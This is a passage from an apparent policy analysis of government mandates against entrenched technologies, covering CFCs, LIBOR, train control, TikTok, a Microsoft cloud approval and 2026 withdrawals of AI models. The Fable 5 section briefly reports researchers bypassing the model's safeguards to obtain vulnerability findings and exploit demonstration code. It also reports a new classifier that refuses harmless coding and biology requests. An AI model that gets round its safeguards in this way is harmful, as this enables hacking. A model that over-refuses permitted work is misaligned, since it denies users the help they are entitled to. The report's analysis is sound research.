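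A different bias makes regulators look more powerful than they are. Agencies may avoid or weaken orders they expect to fail, so the orders they issue are likely to be the easier ones, and nobody keeps a list of those they avoided or weakened.

### The phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

Industry relied heavily on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1980s. They were used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners, to make foam and aerosols, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned that CFCs could drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

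The 1987 Montreal Protocol required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs in 1989, cut it by a fifth from 1993 and halve it from 1998. As the evidence of damage grew and companies developed substitutes, governments tightened the schedule. In 1990 they agreed to end consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to the start of 1996, though developing countries had until 2010.

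Most developed countries met the 1996 deadline, with small exemptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Russia missed it but, with international funding, stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

The treaty limited production and trade but let people keep using equipment they already had. A family could keep its refrigerator until it wore out, and repairers could refill old machines with recycled CFCs. This grandfathering spared users most of the switching cost, because they bought a CFC-free refrigerator only when they needed a new one anyway. The lasting drawback is that old equipment and foam still leak CFCs.

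The industry was also unusually cooperative. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, could expect to sell the substitutes, and it came to support international limits in 1986. Treaty members restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members set up a fund that has provided billions of dollars to help developing countries comply.

Enforcement was imperfect. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The episode involved new illegal production, so it is more relevant to monitoring than to dependence on old equipment.

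### Replacing the LIBOR interest rate

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates that lenders and investors used to calculate payments. A company might borrow at "LIBOR plus 2%", so that its payments rose and fell with market rates. *The end of LIBOR* (2024), a statement from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England, puts the value of contracts that once used LIBOR at about $400 trillion. Most of this was in derivatives, whose stated value is the sum used to calculate payments and is far larger than the payments themselves. Derivatives made up $214 trillion of the $223 trillion in dollar LIBOR contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The LIBOR Transition*.

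LIBOR rates came from a panel of banks that each reported what it would have to pay to borrow without collateral. After the 2008 financial crisis, investigators found that some banks had misreported their rates, sometimes to profit from the result. Banks also made so few of these loans that even honest reports depended heavily on judgement. Regulators first tried to repair LIBOR by requiring banks to base their reports on real transactions where possible, but there were too few.

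The ARRC, a committee of market participants that the Federal Reserve convened in 2014 to find a replacement for LIBOR, describes the transition as one of the most complicated that financial markets have ever had to make (ARRC, 2023). In June 2017, the committee chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which reflects a large volume of actual overnight loans. Most firms treated SOFR as a precaution until July, when Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, announced that the panel banks had agreed to go on reporting only until the end of 2021 and that he could not guarantee LIBOR after that.

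Existing contracts were the hardest problem. Most covered what to do if LIBOR was missing for a few days, but few had workable terms for its permanent end. Many variable-rate bonds would have frozen at the last published rate, and many business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. Changing the terms often required every lender or bondholder to agree, which could be impossible when thousands of investors held a bond. Derivatives were easier to change because the industry's trade association wrote a standard amendment that firms could adopt for all their contracts at once.

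Regulators dealt with the remaining contracts in three ways. First, they gave many contracts time to expire by keeping the most widely used dollar rates going until June 2023. The FSB, an international body that monitors the financial system, said the extension was meant only to let old contracts expire. The Congressional Research Service calculated that about two-thirds of the dollar contracts outstanding at the end of 2020, by value, would mature before July 2023.

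Congress then changed many of the remaining contracts by law. The Structured Finance Association, an industry group campaigning for legislation, estimated that contracts worth about $16 trillion could not realistically be amended. The LIBOR Act, which became law in March 2022, covered US contracts without a workable clause for replacing LIBOR. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) chose rates based on SOFR that would automatically replace LIBOR in these contracts, and the Act prevented the switch from interrupting or ending them.

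For contracts that the US law did not reach, the FCA compelled LIBOR's administrator to publish a "synthetic" rate. This appeared under LIBOR's name, but the administrator calculated it from the new market rates plus a fixed adjustment, without asking any banks. According to the FSB (2023), the FCA allowed the synthetic dollar rate in all old contracts except derivatives that go through a clearing house. The FCA ended the different versions of LIBOR in stages:

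| Date | What ended |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Bank panels for sterling, euro, Swiss franc and yen, and for two little-used dollar rates |
| End of 2022 | Synthetic yen rates |
| June 2023 | Remaining dollar panels |
| March 2024 | Last synthetic sterling rate |
| September 2024 | Last synthetic dollar rates |

LIBOR's replacement is strong evidence that deep dependence doesn't prevent major changes. The old rate is gone, and ARRC reports that the transition avoided serious disruption, though it is assessing its own work. The change was still slow and expensive. The main dollar panels closed 18 months later than Bailey had first indicated, and firms spent billions of dollars and millions of hours on the transition.

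Regulators had one big advantage: the banks supplying LIBOR wanted to stop. The FCA had spent years persuading them to stay on the panels, and if it had done nothing, LIBOR would probably have collapsed. Users therefore could not save the old rate by resisting. Boeing, in contrast, wanted to keep selling the 737 with its existing alerts.

Many of the banks that fell short of the risk-data principles still managed to remove LIBOR from their old computer systems when they had to. LIBOR had a fixed end date and it was obvious when a bank had finished removing it, whereas a bank with poor risk data could keep operating and argue about whether it complied. Replacing one interest rate with another was also a narrower task than reorganising a bank's data.

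### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train if the driver misses a red signal or goes too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, had called for such technology since 1969. In September 2008, a commuter train driver in Los Angeles who was texting passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Weeks later, Congress required the system on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals, with a deadline of 31 December 2015.

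An earlier version of the bill would have let the government grant two-year extensions, but Congress removed that power, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015). The agency, which regulates railway safety, could fine a railway up to $25,000 per violation per day and stop trains on particular routes, but it could not extend the deadline.

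Railways could not buy the system ready-made. *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists more than 20 major components. Some had already existed in some form, but nobody had designed or tested them to work together this way. The equipment also had to work on other companies' trains, because American railways often run trains on one another's tracks. One large freight railway had to decide which of 260 such companies needed the equipment. GAO found that 20 of the 29 railways it interviewed expected to finish one to five years late.

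Government agencies added to the delay. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Railroads, Shippers, Labor, and Retailers Agree that the Positive Train Control Deadline* (2015), the FCC halted construction of radio poles for over a year while it worked out how to review their effects on historic and tribal sites. GAO criticised the railway regulator for collecting too little information to follow each company's progress.

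In August 2015, the Federal Railroad Administration told Congress that it intended to enforce the deadline. The next month, according to Argus Media's *US railroads warn of severe service disruptions* (2015), three of the largest railways warned that they might have to halt or sharply reduce freight and passenger traffic. Fortune (2015) reported that one of them, BNSF, was seriously considering suspending service. Water companies told Congress that they could run out of chemicals for disinfecting drinking water, and farm groups feared a fertiliser shortage.

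The warnings of a shutdown helped the railways' case for an extension, and the committee that collected them supported one. The warnings were still plausible, because running trains after the deadline would have broken the law and exposed the companies to fines, lawsuits and problems with insurance. A tougher penalty made a shutdown more likely, and the government could not accept one, so its threat to enforce the deadline was not credible.

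Congress gave way in October 2015 and extended the deadline to the end of 2018, but it made the new deadline harder to ignore. The Positive Train Control Enforcement and Implementation Act, part of *114th Congress Public Law 73*, required railways to report their progress every year. A railway could have up to two more years only if it had installed all the hardware, acquired the necessary radio frequencies, trained staff and begun advanced testing or operation.

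At the end of 2018, four of the 41 railways said they had finished, and the other 37 wanted more time. But the railways had made a lot of progress. Between the third quarters of 2016 and 2018, the share of track segments completed rose from 20% to 94% for freight railways and from 13% to 77% for passenger railways, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement on Positive Train Control Implementation*. By 29 December 2020, positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required miles, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced. The government had provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans, and the railways had spent more than $5.5 billion of private money by 2015.

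The result fits the modest claim that entrenchment delays change without preventing it. The mandate also came to cover fewer lines, though the technical standard stayed the same. After the railways' trade association sued, the regulator relaxed its rules on which lines needed the system, and its changes together reduced the total from about 70,000 miles to 60,000.

Much of the delay came from having to invent the system, which would have taken time even if few people had relied on trains. Dependence does more to explain why Congress could not hold the railways to the original 2015 deadline. The accident investigators estimated that the technology would have saved about 300 lives over the previous 46 years, or six or seven a year. At that rate, five years without it would mean about 33 more deaths. The extension probably caused fewer, because railways switched the system on gradually and most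 could not have met the original deadline anyway.

### The law on TikTok

In April 2024, Congress ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American operations of its video app TikTok by 19 January 2025 or lose access to US app stores and hosting companies. Lawmakers feared that China's government could obtain users' data or influence what users saw. While the bill was in committee, TikTok had urged its roughly 170 million American users to call Congress. The campaign failed, at least at first, and the committee approved the bill unanimously that same day.

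The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok went offline for American users late the next day but returned within hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On 20 January, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He then delayed enforcement four more times, the last time until January 2026.

The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that there were binding agreements for a sale. No such agreements existed in January 2025. The law set penalties of up to $5,000 for each user to whom an app store or hosting company provided the app. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 2025, when they restored it after the Justice Department assured them that they would not face penalties.

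The ownership deal closed on 22 January 2026, about a year after the deadline. A new joint venture took over TikTok's American app, with Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investment company MGX holding 15% each. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the law would treat the venture as under Chinese control. The venture retrains ByteDance's recommendation algorithm on American users' data, while ByteDance keeps businesses such as advertising and online shopping. The law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm, and some members of Congress questioned whether the deal complied, so the change may have been weaker than Congress intended.

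The delay in enforcing the TikTok law is better evidence of political choice than of entrenchment. The app's popularity probably contributed, but switching costs explain little of the delay. Viewers could have moved to Instagram or YouTube quite easily, although people who earned a living from their TikTok audiences had more to lose. Trump had come to like the app and credited it with helping him win young voters. China's government had to approve the transfer of the algorithm, and the sale became part of wider trade negotiations. Trump could have enforced the law without stopping any essential service.

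### The Microsoft cloud service that agencies already used

Dependence more directly affected the US government's approval of GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services before certifying them for use across the government. Its rules allowed agencies to use a service during the review. The Justice Department adopted GCC High in early 2020, and other agencies and military contractors followed.

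According to internal documents and interviews that ProPublica published in 2026, FedRAMP asked Microsoft in 2020 for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between computers. Reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this detail. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP still did not have what it needed. It ended the review in October 2023, which meant Microsoft would have to start again.

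Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team could examine only two of the many services in the package. It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed security flaws, and reported that it lacked confidence in the system's overall security. But the team also warned in its summary that "not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". FedRAMP approved GCC-H on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a report on its deficiencies.

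This is unusually good evidence that dependence weakened a regulator, because the reviewers recorded dependence as a reason for the decision at the time. FedRAMP had the legal power to refuse, and it had already ended the review once, when fewer agencies were using GCC High. By allowing agencies to adopt the service before it was approved, the government had helped create the dependence that later made refusal so hard.

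FedRAMP also faced other pressures. The Justice Department official who had approved GCC High lobbied FedRAMP to do the same, and Microsoft hired her in 2025, which it says was unrelated. Microsoft also told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had never set a clear standard for the diagrams. It describes the approval as the result of a multi-year review and says it must continue to report on the service's security. The reviewers approved GCC High without being able to tell whether it was safe.

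### Which conditions went with success

The table compares these cases with the aircraft, telecom and bank cases on six conditions that might help a mandate succeed. Several entries are judgements that another reader could reasonably dispute.

| Mandate and result | Ready substitute | Funding | Who had to act | Staged deadlines | Credible penalty | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs: full change, mostly on time | For some uses at first, later for most | Public money for developing countries | A few producers, then many manufacturers | Yes | Yes, trade restrictions | Yes, ozone loss |
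| LIBOR: full change, somewhat late | Yes | Private | One administrator, thousands of firms | Yes | Yes, the rate would end | Partly, manipulation scandals |
| Train control: full change, five years late | No | Mostly private, with public grants and loans | 41 railways and companies sharing their tracks | Only after 2015 | Not in 2015, more so later | Yes, fatal crashes |
| TikTok: a year late and possibly weaker | Yes for most viewers | Private | One owner, its buyers and two governments | No | No, president declined to enforce | No, mainly a feared harm |
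| Microsoft cloud: approved with major questions open | Yes, but costly to adopt | No money for switching | One supplier, many agencies | No | No, refusal would disrupt agencies | Partly, hacks of related products |
| 737 MAX alerts: weaker and late | Yes on other Boeing jets | Private | One manufacturer, many airlines | Not for full modern alerting | No, Congress lifted the deadline | Yes, two crashes |
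| Rural telecom equipment: late, many projects unfinished | Yes | Public, but incomplete until 2025 | Dozens of carriers | No, one deadline with extensions | Partly, repayment of funds | No, mainly a feared harm |
| Bank risk data: late and incomplete | No | Private, often too little | About 30 banks | No | Rarely | Yes, the 2008 crisis |

Staged deadlines are the feature most closely associated with success. All three mandates that achieved a full change eventually had them, and none of the other five did. Stages let a regulator notice early when a company is falling behind, and they give companies less reason to wait and hope for a reprieve. They may also reflect some other cause of success, such as a government determined enough to plan carefully.

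A credible penalty explains the outcomes almost as well, but the reasoning is partly circular, because it is easy to judge a threat's credibility by whether people complied or the government backed down. A ready substitute seems to help but isn't enough, since rural carriers were late despite having one, and railways succeeded without one. Banks replaced LIBOR with private funding alone, but small carriers needed public money.

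Visible harm seems to help governments pass a law more than it helps them enforce it. Fatal crashes led Congress to set strict deadlines for train control and the 737 MAX, but it postponed the first and removed the second when enforcing them was about to cause disruption.

A mandate's success probably depends less on how many parties must change than on whether the regulator can act on a few suppliers who have little reason to resist. LIBOR's replacement involved thousands of firms, while only one manufacturer had to redesign the MAX. The banks that produced LIBOR wanted to stop, and CFC producers could sell substitutes. Boeing and Microsoft were each a single supplier, but both had a profitable product to defend.

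Eight hand-picked cases cannot establish any of this. If a condition has no effect and is equally likely to be present or absent in each case, the chance that it is present in every success and absent in every failure is 1 in 256. The chance that at least one of six such conditions fits this pattern is about 2%. But if three of the eight entries for each condition are open to interpretation, only the other five need to match by chance, and the probability rises to about 17%. Choosing the conditions after reading the cases raises it further.

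Changes within a single case are more persuasive than differences between cases, because the technology and most of the people stay the same. Rural carriers reported fewer financial obstacles after full funding arrived, firms took LIBOR's replacement seriously after Bailey named a date, and railways equipped most of their track after Congress set conditions for further delay. Extra time may still explain part of this progress.

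## Government orders to withdraw AI already in use

Three government orders since 2023 have cut people off from AI models they were already using. Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023. In 2026, the US Defense Department removed one company's models from its own systems. The US Commerce Department then issued an export-control order that led the same company to switch off two newer models worldwide. The Defense Department's removal took about seven months, and the other two orders took effect almost immediately. By comparison, some American carriers are still removing Huawei equipment six years after Congress passed the law behind the removal programme. But the AI models had been in use for much less time, and their users had close substitutes.

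### The dispute over military uses of Claude

Anthropic, an American company, makes the Claude family of AI models. In late 2024 it became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. Military staff used Claude to summarise intelligence, search large datasets and write software. The data-analysis company Palantir also built Claude into the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and choose targets. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the classified networks.

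The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic wanted to rule out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In mid-February, a senior official argued that these limits left a large grey area and that the military could not negotiate each use separately, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The official said the government might end the relationship, but that there would have to be an "orderly replacement". So even before anyone had issued an order, officials expected that they could not stop using Claude immediately. Besides these practical objections, senior defence officials had been frustrated with the company for some time and welcomed a public fight, a source told Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

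On 27 February, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage or spy on government systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider.

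Most agencies outside the military had to stop using Anthropic's systems immediately, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use* (Werner, 2026). The military got six months, and *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) notes that Claude was already widely embedded in its systems. The United States was also about to go to war with Iran, and the military kept using Claude in that war after the order. The government gave its most dependent users the most time, even though it had called the product a threat to national security.

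### Removing Claude from military systems

Within hours of the February orders, OpenAI announced a deal to supply its own models for classified networks. A person close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was simple, but reworking everything people had built around Claude was slow.

According to a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times in March, Maven relied on many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software. Developers expected to lose agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. One official said some staff had gone back to searching data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

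Replacement systems also needed security approval before use on military networks. One contractor told Reuters that recertification could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, said certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) compared the task to removing suppliers from telecom networks. On 17 March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

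Some users also resisted. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay too, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ran out. Like a provider that expects the government to back down, users who expect a settlement have little reason to comply promptly, and their delay makes the deadline harder to meet.

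Customers with several suppliers complained less. Lockheed Martin, one of the largest military contractors, expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Ten defence start-ups backed by one investor had stopped using Claude for defence work and were already replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. These companies depended on the Pentagon for business, so they had good reason to comply quickly and to say doing so was easy.

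*The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that by early June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected the rest to be finished by the end of the month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report that Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The six-month deadline in the February orders fell on 27 August, so the removal finished over a month late.

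The courts did not stop the move. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one supply-chain designation and the wider measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

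### Conflicting accounts of Maven

Michael said in September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago", but the BBC's sources said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Maven was probably the system that relied most heavily on Claude. If Michael is right, the Pentagon dealt with some of its heaviest dependence early. If the BBC's sources are right, Maven was among the last systems to change, as one would expect if entrenchment slowed the removal.

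Both accounts could be partly true, because different users of Maven may have moved at different times. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel said on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude as part of Maven. Michael may also have meant that Palantir had installed other models, while some units still ran older workflows. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in describing the departure as quick and painless.

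### Why the removal beat the forecasts

Seven months is much less than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had suggested, but that range was for certifying a new system to replace an old one. Much of the software around Claude may have needed only a new model and some rebuilding. The Pentagon also controlled its own security reviews, so it could review these replacements first. And most of the people who predicted in March that the removal would take a long time had opposed it. The people who know most about switching costs are often those who would have to pay them, as with the railways that warned of a shutdown and Boeing when it estimated the cost of new cockpit alerts.

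A completed removal can also hide a loss of quality. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster. In March, an IT contractor had called Claude the best model and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both may have been right at the time, since the companies released new models in between. But neither offered test results, and Michael's 90% figure, which measures how much had moved, doesn't show how well the replacements worked.

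Some problems caused by replacing an AI model are hard to see in any progress figure. A former Pentagon official told Scientific American that experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. After the switch, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. This mainly affects the people who had built the most elaborate workflows.

The surrounding software can also matter more than the model. One US official told Vincent that a task that takes 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the restrictions on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools, where users could not build agents or connect the models to their email. Complaints like this therefore do not show that the replacement models were worse.

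### The June 2026 export-control order

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either (Kahn, 2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

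Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the company shut the models down that evening. A regulator can therefore have a hosted model withdrawn within hours, although in this case the withdrawal affected far more people than the order required.

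Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. However, the company, which had an obvious commercial interest in the matter, objected that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a whole model and that the process was neither transparent nor fair.

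The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. In a letter described by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in dealing with the risks. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls entirely, as Lutnick confirmed in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

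*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on countries' access to advanced AI, calls the order a legally required withdrawal that the provider cannot fix. This is true in that Anthropic could not lawfully restore access by itself, but it could give the government a reason to lift the order. Over the 18 days, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

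The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. So the order led to a change in how a widely available AI system behaved, but it also inconvenienced some users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said it would refine the classifier to block fewer harmless requests.

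### What programmers did without Fable 5

The Next Web reported that developers who had been trying out Fable 5 went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to earlier Claude models. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured the switch on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and propose changes to it through pull requests. Claude Code often adds the model's name to a pull request, so Hua could see which Claude model the programmer had used.

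The study followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order. The table covers only their pull requests that named a Claude model, and shows which models those requests named.

| Period | Share naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 available, before the order | 82% |
| Suspension | Under 1% (75% named Opus 4.8) |
| First two weeks after access returned | 27% |

Hua then compared these programmers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to account for anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The Fable 5 users did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable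 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, including those made without Claude's help.

This is strong evidence that losing Fable 5 barely disrupted these programmers, but they had used it for only three days. They could switch to Opus 4.8 in the same programming tool, which scored about 11 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on a test of repairing software. Hua suggests that Opus 4.8 could already do most of the tasks they gave to AI. A company that had spent a year building a product around Fable 5's behaviour might have had much more trouble.

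The measure also misses some kinds of harm. Programmers merged 95% of the sampled requests themselves, so a merge shows that the programmer was satisfied, but the code could still be bad. Before the release, the group merged 93% of its requests within a week, so a better model could raise the rate only a little. Requests that name a model make up only about 1% of all merged Claude Code requests, though Hua found similar results when including the same programmers' other requests.

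The 27% may reflect a loss of trust in a model that a government could remove, but price, more frequent blocking and satisfaction with Opus 4.8 could also explain why many programmers did not return. The independent developer Willison (2026) wrote on 12 July that uncertainty over access to Fable was driving users to OpenAI. By then, Anthropic was also limiting how much of their allowance subscribers could use on Fable 5 and planning to charge extra for it.

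### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority had taken a similar step three years earlier, on 1 April 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT four months after OpenAI released it. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing massive amounts of personal data to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. In the first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, they examined over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Output here means the chance that a programmer would release a finished version of some software on a given day, which was normally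 only 2.4%. The fall occurred only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity did not change measurably. Programmers without an affiliation showed no effect.

A larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that version a year later. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. For example, if the share of active programmers fell by three percentage points in Italy and two elsewhere, the method would attribute one point to the ban.

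The new study found no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and the quality of their work also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing this group down, because less experienced programmers found the errors harder to notice and correct.

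The result is weak evidence of what would happen if Italy lost access to AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. Programmers could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and guides to doing so soon appeared online. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians increased their use of such tools. The study therefore measures the effect of making one new product harder to reach. It also covers only the first week, before anyone could know how long the ban would last.

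### Why withdrawal was possible

In each case, users had somewhere else to go. How long they had been using the system varied much more.

| Order | Time in use before the order | Substitutes | Speed and duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | About four months | Copilot, Claude and Bard | Blocked at once, for about four weeks | OpenAI responded to privacy concerns |
| Pentagon, Claude | Over a year on classified networks | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | Removed over about seven months | Pentagon changed suppliers |
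| Commerce Department, Fable 5 | Three days | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and others | Disabled the same day, for 19 days | Anthropic added a stricter filter |

Of the three removals, the slowest was the one in which people had built the most around the model. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, and military security reviews would have taken time even for a lightly used product. But the details also suggest that dependence slowed the removal. The Pentagon could install another model fairly easily, while rebuilding workflows, getting approvals and learning how the new model behaved took months.

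The number of users was a poor guide to how hard the AI was to withdraw. Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but almost nobody had had time to build systems on it. The Pentagon had far fewer users, yet removal there was much slower. A regulator judging whether it can enforce an order should therefore ask how many systems would need rebuilding, as well as how many people have an account.

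Anthropic could not have switched off Claude for the Pentagon the way it switched off Fable 5. According to Popular AI, Palantir hosted Claude inside the military's secure networks, and Anthropic could neither see directly how the Pentagon used it nor enforce its restrictions technically. The June order is evidence that a provider can cut off a hosted model almost immediately, but the Pentagon case is better evidence of how quickly a large organisation can replace a model once it has decided to.

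### Replacing a supplier and regulating one

The Pentagon acted mainly as a customer, so it could buy from someone else if it disliked a supplier's terms, and it could decide for itself how much disruption to accept. It could also give orders to the staff who had to carry out the withdrawal. One official told Reuters that they were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A regulator that ordered every hospital to stop using a model would instead impose the disruption on organisations that could ask for waivers, lobby ministers or go to court.

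Anthropic also made the removal easier by cooperating. It fought the supply-chain label but did not claim a right to keep the contract. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would support a smooth transition so that troops did not lose important tools during a war. A provider that depended on one customer for most of its income might have been less cooperative.

The removal also affected only one supplier, so rivals could take over the work. Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying solely on one model, whoever made it, and that its first priority was now to have several. Having several would make it easier to remove any one of them, but would help much less if they all had the same fault.

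The Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic had placed on military uses, and replaced Claude to escape them. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections for its own models, and later amended its agreements after criticism. The Pentagon did not ask for any model to be made safer, so the removal shows that a government can replace a model in use, but not that it could get a dangerous behaviour corrected while people still relied on the model.

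The June order is closer to that situation, because the government withdrew a model over a safety concern and restored it after the provider had changed its safeguards. But the change addressed one narrow technique, and Anthropic made it with a filter, without retraining the main model. The government could also keep Fable 5 offline without much disruption, since customers had barely started using it and could fall back on Opus 4.8. Similarly, when regulators grounded the 737 MAX, thousands of older 737s kept flying. If banks and hospitals had relied on Fable 5 for two years, shutting it down would have put more pressure on Anthropic to repair it, but also more pressure on the government to restore it before the repair was ready.

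## Measurements of dependence on AI models

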